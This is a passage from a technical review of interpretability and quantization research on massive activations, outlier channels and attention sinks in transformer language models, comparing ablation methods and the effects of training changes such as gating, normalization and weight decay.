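Needing different remedies doesn't show that the two kinds have separate causes. Whether a remedy works depends on how the large values are arranged where they are rounded. In the invented grid, per-token scales would fix channel B whatever produced the 2,000, and would fail on channel A even if the same weight had produced its 8s. Nor does the fact that LLM.int8() handles both kinds show that they are the same thing.

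The prefix is a little more informative because it changes the model's activations, not just how they are stored. If a token needed its own massive activation to have outlier channels, those channels would disappear from the text once the massive activations moved to the prefix. In LLaMA2-7B, SmoothQuant went from harmful to slightly helpful after Son and colleagues added a prefix (5.98 to 5.87), which suggests that some large channels remained. However, the massive activations still exist in the prefix, and every later token can attend to them.

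### What zeroing removes, and what an average keeps

Zeroing either kind ruins many models, but zeroing removes a constant as well as information. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) splits each persistent outlier channel into a level shared by all tokens and a remainder that differs between them:

Xₜₖ = Lₖ + (Xₜₖ − Lₖ)

Setting the channel to its average removes only the second part.

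*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several such replacements, including zero, the average at the same position in other texts, a value taken from another input, and the constant that does the least harm. Researchers generally consider zero the harshest. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual reason, which is that zeroing one component can push later ones into states that never occurred in training, so even an irrelevant component looks important. In image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing much less damaging than replacing a value with its average, perhaps because zero is a common value for many units in these networks.

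"Average" can also mean several things, and for a massive activation the choice decides the result. In the invented grid, the 2,000 in channel B has three possible replacements:

- its average at the first token of many texts, which is about 2,000
- the average of channel B over all tokens, which is 20.2
- the average of the whole grid, which is 4.5

Mingjie Sun and colleagues used an average that keeps the massive activation, and their models were unharmed. Raman and colleagues used the average of the whole grid, which is practically zero compared with a massive activation. When they applied it to the output of the down-projection, LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity rose to 1.12 million, almost the same as when they used zero. The two results are therefore consistent.

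No one seems to have published the equivalent test for outlier features, which would set each channel to its average value at every token. Dettmers and colleagues set the channels to zero instead. Kovaleva and colleagues in effect did the same, and Puccetti and colleagues repeated Kovaleva's experiment on eight language tasks.

Raman and colleagues came closest to this test when they replaced extreme entries of the learned scale with the average scale. When the threshold for extreme entries was six standard deviations, LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.35, and with a threshold of two it reached 61.9. Replacing random entries never raised it above 8.04. But using the average scale shrinks a channel to roughly ordinary strength, which changes the constant and keeps the variation in reduced form, nearly the reverse of what the test requires.

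Replacing values with their average also suits outlier features less well than massive activations. Channel A has an average of 6.05, which is not typical of any token. Using it everywhere would lower 75 tokens by about 2, raise the other 25 by nearly 6, and erase the difference between the two groups. If a model uses that difference, the replacement will do harm even if the constant also matters. BERT's outlier channels seem to carry such information, since Puccetti and colleagues found that their values correlate with token frequency. Setting those channels to their averages would probably do more damage than doing the same to LLaMA2's massive activations, though perhaps much less than setting them to zero.

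## What changes in training remove, and what they leave

Zeroing a value in a trained model shows whether that model depends on it, but not whether a model trained without it could do just as well. Several teams have therefore changed the architecture or the training procedure, trained new models, and checked which extreme values still appeared.

If a change in training removes massive activations but leaves attention sinks, then sinks do not require massive activations, and the two cannot be one mechanism. If it removes both, they may have a common cause, but the result doesn't prove it. Even when only the massive activations disappear, the retrained model may produce its sinks in a way that ordinary models don't, so massive activations could still create the sinks in an ordinary model such as Llama 2.

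### One change at a time in 7-billion-parameter models

Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran the widest set of these experiments. They trained a Llama-type model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, then repeated the training many times, changing one thing each time. They give the training length as 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion. For every model, they reported perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads where one token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The table shows a selection of the results.

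| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 512 heads of 8 channels instead of 32 heads of 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
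| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra normalization rescales each block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. With 4,096 channels, a block can then add at most 64 to any channel before the learned scale is applied, so reaching a value of 520 takes at least nine blocks unless that scale is large. The largest activation fell by 86%, while the sink ratio hardly changed.

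DynamicTanh passes each entry separately through a function that levels off for large inputs, so a huge value can't shrink the token's other entries. In Llama 2, normalization makes a spike token's vector nearly constant by shrinking those entries. Yet the model with DynamicTanh has more attention sinks than the unmodified one, and they are still on the first token.

Some of these models may still have massive activations. The maximums of 520 and 153 exceed the threshold of 100, but the team did not report the medians that the definition also requires. Only the model with a maximum of 92 clearly has none. It predicts text as well as the unmodified model, even though zeroing four massive activations ruins LLaMA2-7B. Models evidently come to depend on massive activations during training, although language modelling does not require them.

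Shangwen Sun and colleagues concluded from that same model that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason the model lacks them is that they would damage its value vectors during training. Those vectors seem to come from a stream without input normalization, so a huge entry would reach them at full size.

Sinks and massive activations can also change in opposite directions. Without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, the largest activation tripled and the sink ratio fell by a quarter. Doubling the training tokens halved the largest activation and raised the sink ratio. The proposed explanation is that normalization limits the benefit of a massive activation, because once a token's normalized vector is nearly constant, making the activation larger adds almost nothing.

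The last row of the table shows the widest gap, with a maximum of 38,470 and few sinks. The team took it as evidence that sinks help with short-range prediction, since a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token. However, according to the appendix, the team measured all sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens. If that includes this model, they measured its sinks at positions where the model had never had to predict anything, which may partly explain the low ratio. The comparison without weight decay doesn't have this problem.

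Using smaller heads also separates attention sinks from massive activations, though less sharply. The team expected heads with few channels to have too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. With 512 heads of 8 channels, the sink ratio fell to 11%, but the largest activation was still 1,205. With 32 heads of 8 channels, the sink ratio fell to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291. However, that model also had one-sixteenth of the attention capacity and a perplexity of 11.3, so the joint fall is poor evidence of a common cause.

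Spikes can form without the gated feed-forward block that amplifies them in Llama 2. They reached 3,369 in a model with the older ungated design and 688 in one whose feed-forward blocks were single linear layers. In the linear and attention-only models, the spikes built up over many layers instead of appearing in one.

### Giving attention heads a way to do nothing

Several teams gave attention heads an alternative to attending to a sink, for cases where a head has no useful output, and examined how this affected the extreme values.

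Mingjie Sun and colleagues added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to each head, which belong to no token:

softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V ; v′]

A head can now place its spare attention on k′ and receive the constant v′. The team trained three small GPT-2 models: an ordinary one, one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and one with these explicit biases. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually with depth instead.

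The extra token probably failed to remove the massive activations because it passes through every layer like any other token, so the model still has to keep its vector constant, whereas the key k′ and value v′ are constant from the start. The result supports the team's view that massive activations supply a bias to attention. But the team did not train larger models, and GPT-2 may be an easy case, since the released version performs almost as well with its massive activations set to zero.

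Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, had already proposed much of the explanation that An and colleagues later gave. In their account, a head that should leave a token unchanged needs attention weights of zero, which softmax reaches only if the scores differ infinitely. Training therefore never stops enlarging the differences, or the activations behind them. Their first remedy, clipped softmax, makes exact zeros possible:

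clip( (ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1 )

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, so it no longer drives training to enlarge the scores. The other remedy is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from each token and multiplies by the head's output.

| | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits | Largest value | Kurtosis |
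|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 | 3,076 |
| BERT-base, clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 | 80 |
| BERT-base, gates | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 | 201 |
| OPT-125M | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 | 1,778 |
| OPT-125M, clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 | 19,728 |
| OPT-125M, gates | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 | 18.9 |

Clipped softmax worked in BERT and a small image model but failed in OPT-125M, and the team could not explain why. In OPT-125M, the largest value fell fivefold, but kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme entries dominate the spread and is 3 for a bell curve, rose elevenfold. A smaller maximum therefore doesn't guarantee that outliers matter less. Gates worked in all three models. In the larger OPT-1.3B, they cut the largest value from 428 to 67, but 8-bit rounding still raised perplexity from 12.2 to 30.0.

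It is not obvious which kind of outlier these remedies removed, because neither measure distinguishes a column from a cell. The kurtosis offers a clue. If a share p of the entries holds one huge value and the rest are near zero, kurtosis is about 1/p. A channel that is equally large at every token fills 1/768 of BERT-base's grid, which gives at most about 768. An average of 3,076 requires something rarer, such as a channel that is large at no more than a quarter of the tokens. (This assumes that the team computed kurtosis over the whole grid.)

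That fits what Bondarenko and colleagues found in the last layers of a fine-tuned BERT. Values more than six standard deviations from the mean occurred in only a few channels, and more than 97% of them were associated with separator tokens, periods and commas. Massive activations also typically occur in fixed channels and on tokens with little content. But punctuation can easily make up 6% of a text, enough to meet the token threshold for an outlier feature. BERT's outliers seem to fall between the two kinds, so it would be a mistake to credit the success of these remedies to one kind alone.

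**Where the gate goes.** Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared gates at different points in the attention block, using 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models that they trained on 400 billion tokens. They measured massive activations as the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers, and sinks as the share of attention to the first token.

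| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The last row is a useful control because its gate cannot close. That gate still improves perplexity, but it leaves the sink almost intact and most of the massive activation in place. Removing them therefore depends on being able to silence a head, which the extra parameters alone don't make possible.

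A gate on the values cut the largest activation by 88% but attention to the first token by only 36%. Qiu and colleagues describe this as removing massive activations without reducing the sink. That is an overstatement, but the gate clearly reduced the activation more than the sink. This is probably because of where the gate sits. A gate on the output depends on the token that is reading, so the model can switch a head off for that token. A gate on the values depends instead on the token being read. It can shrink the first token's value without a massive activation, but the reading token's attention weights must still sum to one, so the head may still use the first token as a sink.

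Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their 7-billion-parameter model. Gating each head's output lowered the sink ratio to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186. With learned gates that ignored the input, the figures were 41.3% and 1,884. Gates that depended only on a token's position or identity also left large spikes and many sinks, so the gate has to respond to context. Sinks and massive activations shrank together in this test, as they would if softmax's fixed sum caused both. The normalization experiments show that a shared cause still wouldn't make them one mechanism.

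*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes that attention sinks and massive activations both prevent attention from mixing the tokens' content too much. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, because attention that goes to the sink does not go to other tokens. Massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. Biases, gates and normalization can therefore remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

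One intervention supports this division. When massive activations were completely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back. A sink without a value vector passes nothing on to the tokens that attend to it, so a massive activation may normally keep the sink's content from spreading. This theory fits the gate on the values well, but it is harder to reconcile with gates on each head's output, which removed most of the sinks in both studies.

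**Hybrid models.** Linear attention replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. Hybrid models alternate linear attention with ordinary softmax attention (also called full attention), so researchers can check whether massive activations are tied to the full-attention layers or appear at a certain depth regardless of attention type.

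In models that mix linear and full (softmax) attention, the depth at which massive activations peak depends on where the full-attention layers are. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* covers five types of linear attention, in models where one layer in 12 has full attention. In at least 99.4% of cases, the largest value at the sink token peaked in the layer immediately before full attention. The paper also reports on 340-million-parameter models trained with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth, and this spike moved with that layer. This is good evidence that a nearby full-attention layer causes the spike.

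When full-attention layers were closer together, the values persisted from one to the next. In a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, the activation between spikes averaged 18% of its peak when one layer in 12 had full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Every layer in Llama has full attention, so its long plateau may be a series of such spikes that have merged.

Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the spikes much smaller, but a weak peak remained and became more visible during training. The released Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, show the same pattern. The gated models above may therefore also have a weaker version of it, despite their small maxima. The method follows the largest value of the token that receives the most attention, so it would miss a spike at a token that is not a sink.

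### Adam, weight decay and the choice of channel

None of this explains why the large values sit in single channels. The residual stream has almost no preferred axes. Some quantization methods rotate it without changing what the model computes, once they have folded the normalization's learned scale into the next matrix. A model could therefore spread the same long vector evenly over thousands of channels, and no single value would stand out.

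*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, by McClendon and colleagues, cites work in which Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment with channels. They attributed it to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so parameters with steady gradients all move at about the same speed.

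The size of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two parameters stays at (1, 0). In units of the learning rate, Adam's step is then (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71) and Adam's step to (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in both cases. This example doesn't explain why large values end up along the axes.

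An explanation based on the Adam optimizer applies equally to outlier features and massive activations, since both lie in particular channels. Park and colleagues (2025) acted on this explanation by replacing Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid preferred axes. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and McClendon and colleagues describe it as free of "the usual activation outliers". The phrase could refer to outlier features, massive activations or both, so it is unclear whether changing the optimizer removed both.

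He and colleagues (2024) proposed an "Outlier Protected" block to address outlier features, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues list it among designs that remove what drives attention sinks. A fix for one phenomenon can easily become known as a fix for another.

**Weight decay.** Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), challenged the idea that outliers arise from model size. They trained models with 6 billion parameters under different settings and measured how much accuracy each lost when they rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001. When they kept weight decay at 0.001 but limited the size of the gradients, accuracy rose by 0.41%. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made rounding more harmful.

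The number format used in training mattered too. At a weight decay of 0.01, a model trained in fp16 lost 1.73%, while one trained in bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes, gained 0.77%. With the best settings, even a 52-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing (the paper gives three figures, from a loss of 0.26% to a gain of 0.08%), whereas OPT-66B lost 42%.

These results show that size alone doesn't make a model hard to round, but they are weaker evidence about outlier features. Ahmadian and colleagues applied the 2022 definition, but its threshold of 6 was too high for the models they compared, and adapted versions did not clearly track the loss from rounding. The training changes affected how well models survive rounding, but the link to outlier features is an inference.

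They also noticed that every entry of the learned normalization scale in OPT-6.7B is exactly 1. Raman and colleagues traced many outlier channels in other models to that scale, but a scale of 1 leaves every channel's size unchanged. OPT-6.7B's large channels must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps the residual stream itself or the normalization's learned bias, even though adjusting whole channels repairs the model after 8-bit rounding.

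McClendon and colleagues trained a model with 51 million parameters using different weight decay coefficients λ to measure the effect on massive activations. They found that with stronger decay, the largest activation peaked earlier, and the size of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ.

Their explanation is a balance between two rates. Training enlarges the weights that write to the channel, and weight decay shrinks them by a fraction proportional to λ. The activation, of size m, peaks when the two rates are equal. If the growth rate falls as 1/m², then at the peak

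1/m² ∝ λ, so m ∝ 1/√λ

The team inferred the exponent in 1/m² from the measured peaks, so the formula describes the result but does not independently predict it. Under this formula, cutting the decay from 0.1 to 0.001 would make the peak ten times larger. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run, which is consistent with the jump to 12,275 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Adam contributes to this balance. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients that maintain the large channels corresponded to a growth rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam rescaled the gradients, the rate exceeded 0.01. Without that rescaling, decay would presumably shrink these channels.

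**Random seeds.** The random seed largely determines which channels carry the massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed. The top three channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the top three settled by about training step 4,000 of 143,000 and did not change after that.

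Channel numbers are therefore comparable only within one trained model or its descendants. This strengthens the suspicion that Mixtral descends from Mistral-7B, since two independent training runs would be unlikely to share channel 2070. Differences between training runs may also explain why copies of BERT-base from different repositories have outliers in different channels.

The large channels also compensate for one another. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Similarly, removing neurons from Qin and colleagues' group of four in Llama-3.2-1B did little damage until all four were gone.

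**Gradients.** *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, which holds that massive activations protect earlier layers from an excessive training signal, states the protection as a bound:

gradient at the token ≤ (largest learned scale × incoming gradient) / rms

The rms of a token is the length of its vector divided by √d. The bound led to another retraining experiment, which weakened the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but sinks persisted. If the gradients are already weak, a long vector is less necessary to reduce them.

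McClendon and colleagues tested the bound in their small model by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient rose as the rms fell, so the product of the two stayed nearly constant whichever channel they removed. Removing the largest changed the rms by only about 5%. The protection therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, not on the massive activation in particular.

That distinction is clear in the small model because its largest channel is only one of many large ones. In Llama 2, one or two channels supply nearly all of a spike token's length, so the protection would come almost entirely from the massive activations. The small model's activations also fall outside the usual definition. The team called the largest channel at the sink token the massive activation, and by that definition every model has one.

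### Outlier features, super weights and rogue dimensions

The experiments show that training changes can remove either massive activations or attention sinks without removing the other, but they provide little evidence about the other pairs of phenomena. No team counted outlier features with a fixed test before and after a change that removed massive activations. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-Next, a released hybrid model with output gates on its full-attention layers. The model has a channel that is large at every token but no prominent massive activations.

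Gates that remove massive activations but leave large channels in place would produce this pattern, but Qwen3-Next has no ungated version for comparison. The learned scale may also shrink that channel too much for it to count as an outlier feature.

Nobody searched the retrained models for super weights either. The attention-only model of Shangwen Sun and colleagues has no feed-forward blocks, and therefore no down-projections, so it cannot have a super weight in the strict sense. Its largest activation was still 637, and it had more sinks than the unmodified model, which is indirect evidence that neither requires a super weight. A single entry in an attention block's output matrix could conceivably have the same effect, but the values grew gradually over many layers, which makes that less likely. The models with extra normalization would be worth searching too, since normalization limits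 how much any one weight can add to the residual stream.

The measurement still missing for rogue dimensions is how much each channel contributes to cosine similarity. The largest activation can't stand in for it, because a training change could remove every massive activation at the first token while barely changing the average similarity, or flatten a channel that dominates similarity without lowering the largest activation. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, so other researchers could measure each channel's contribution, count outlier features and look for super weights in those models without training new ones.
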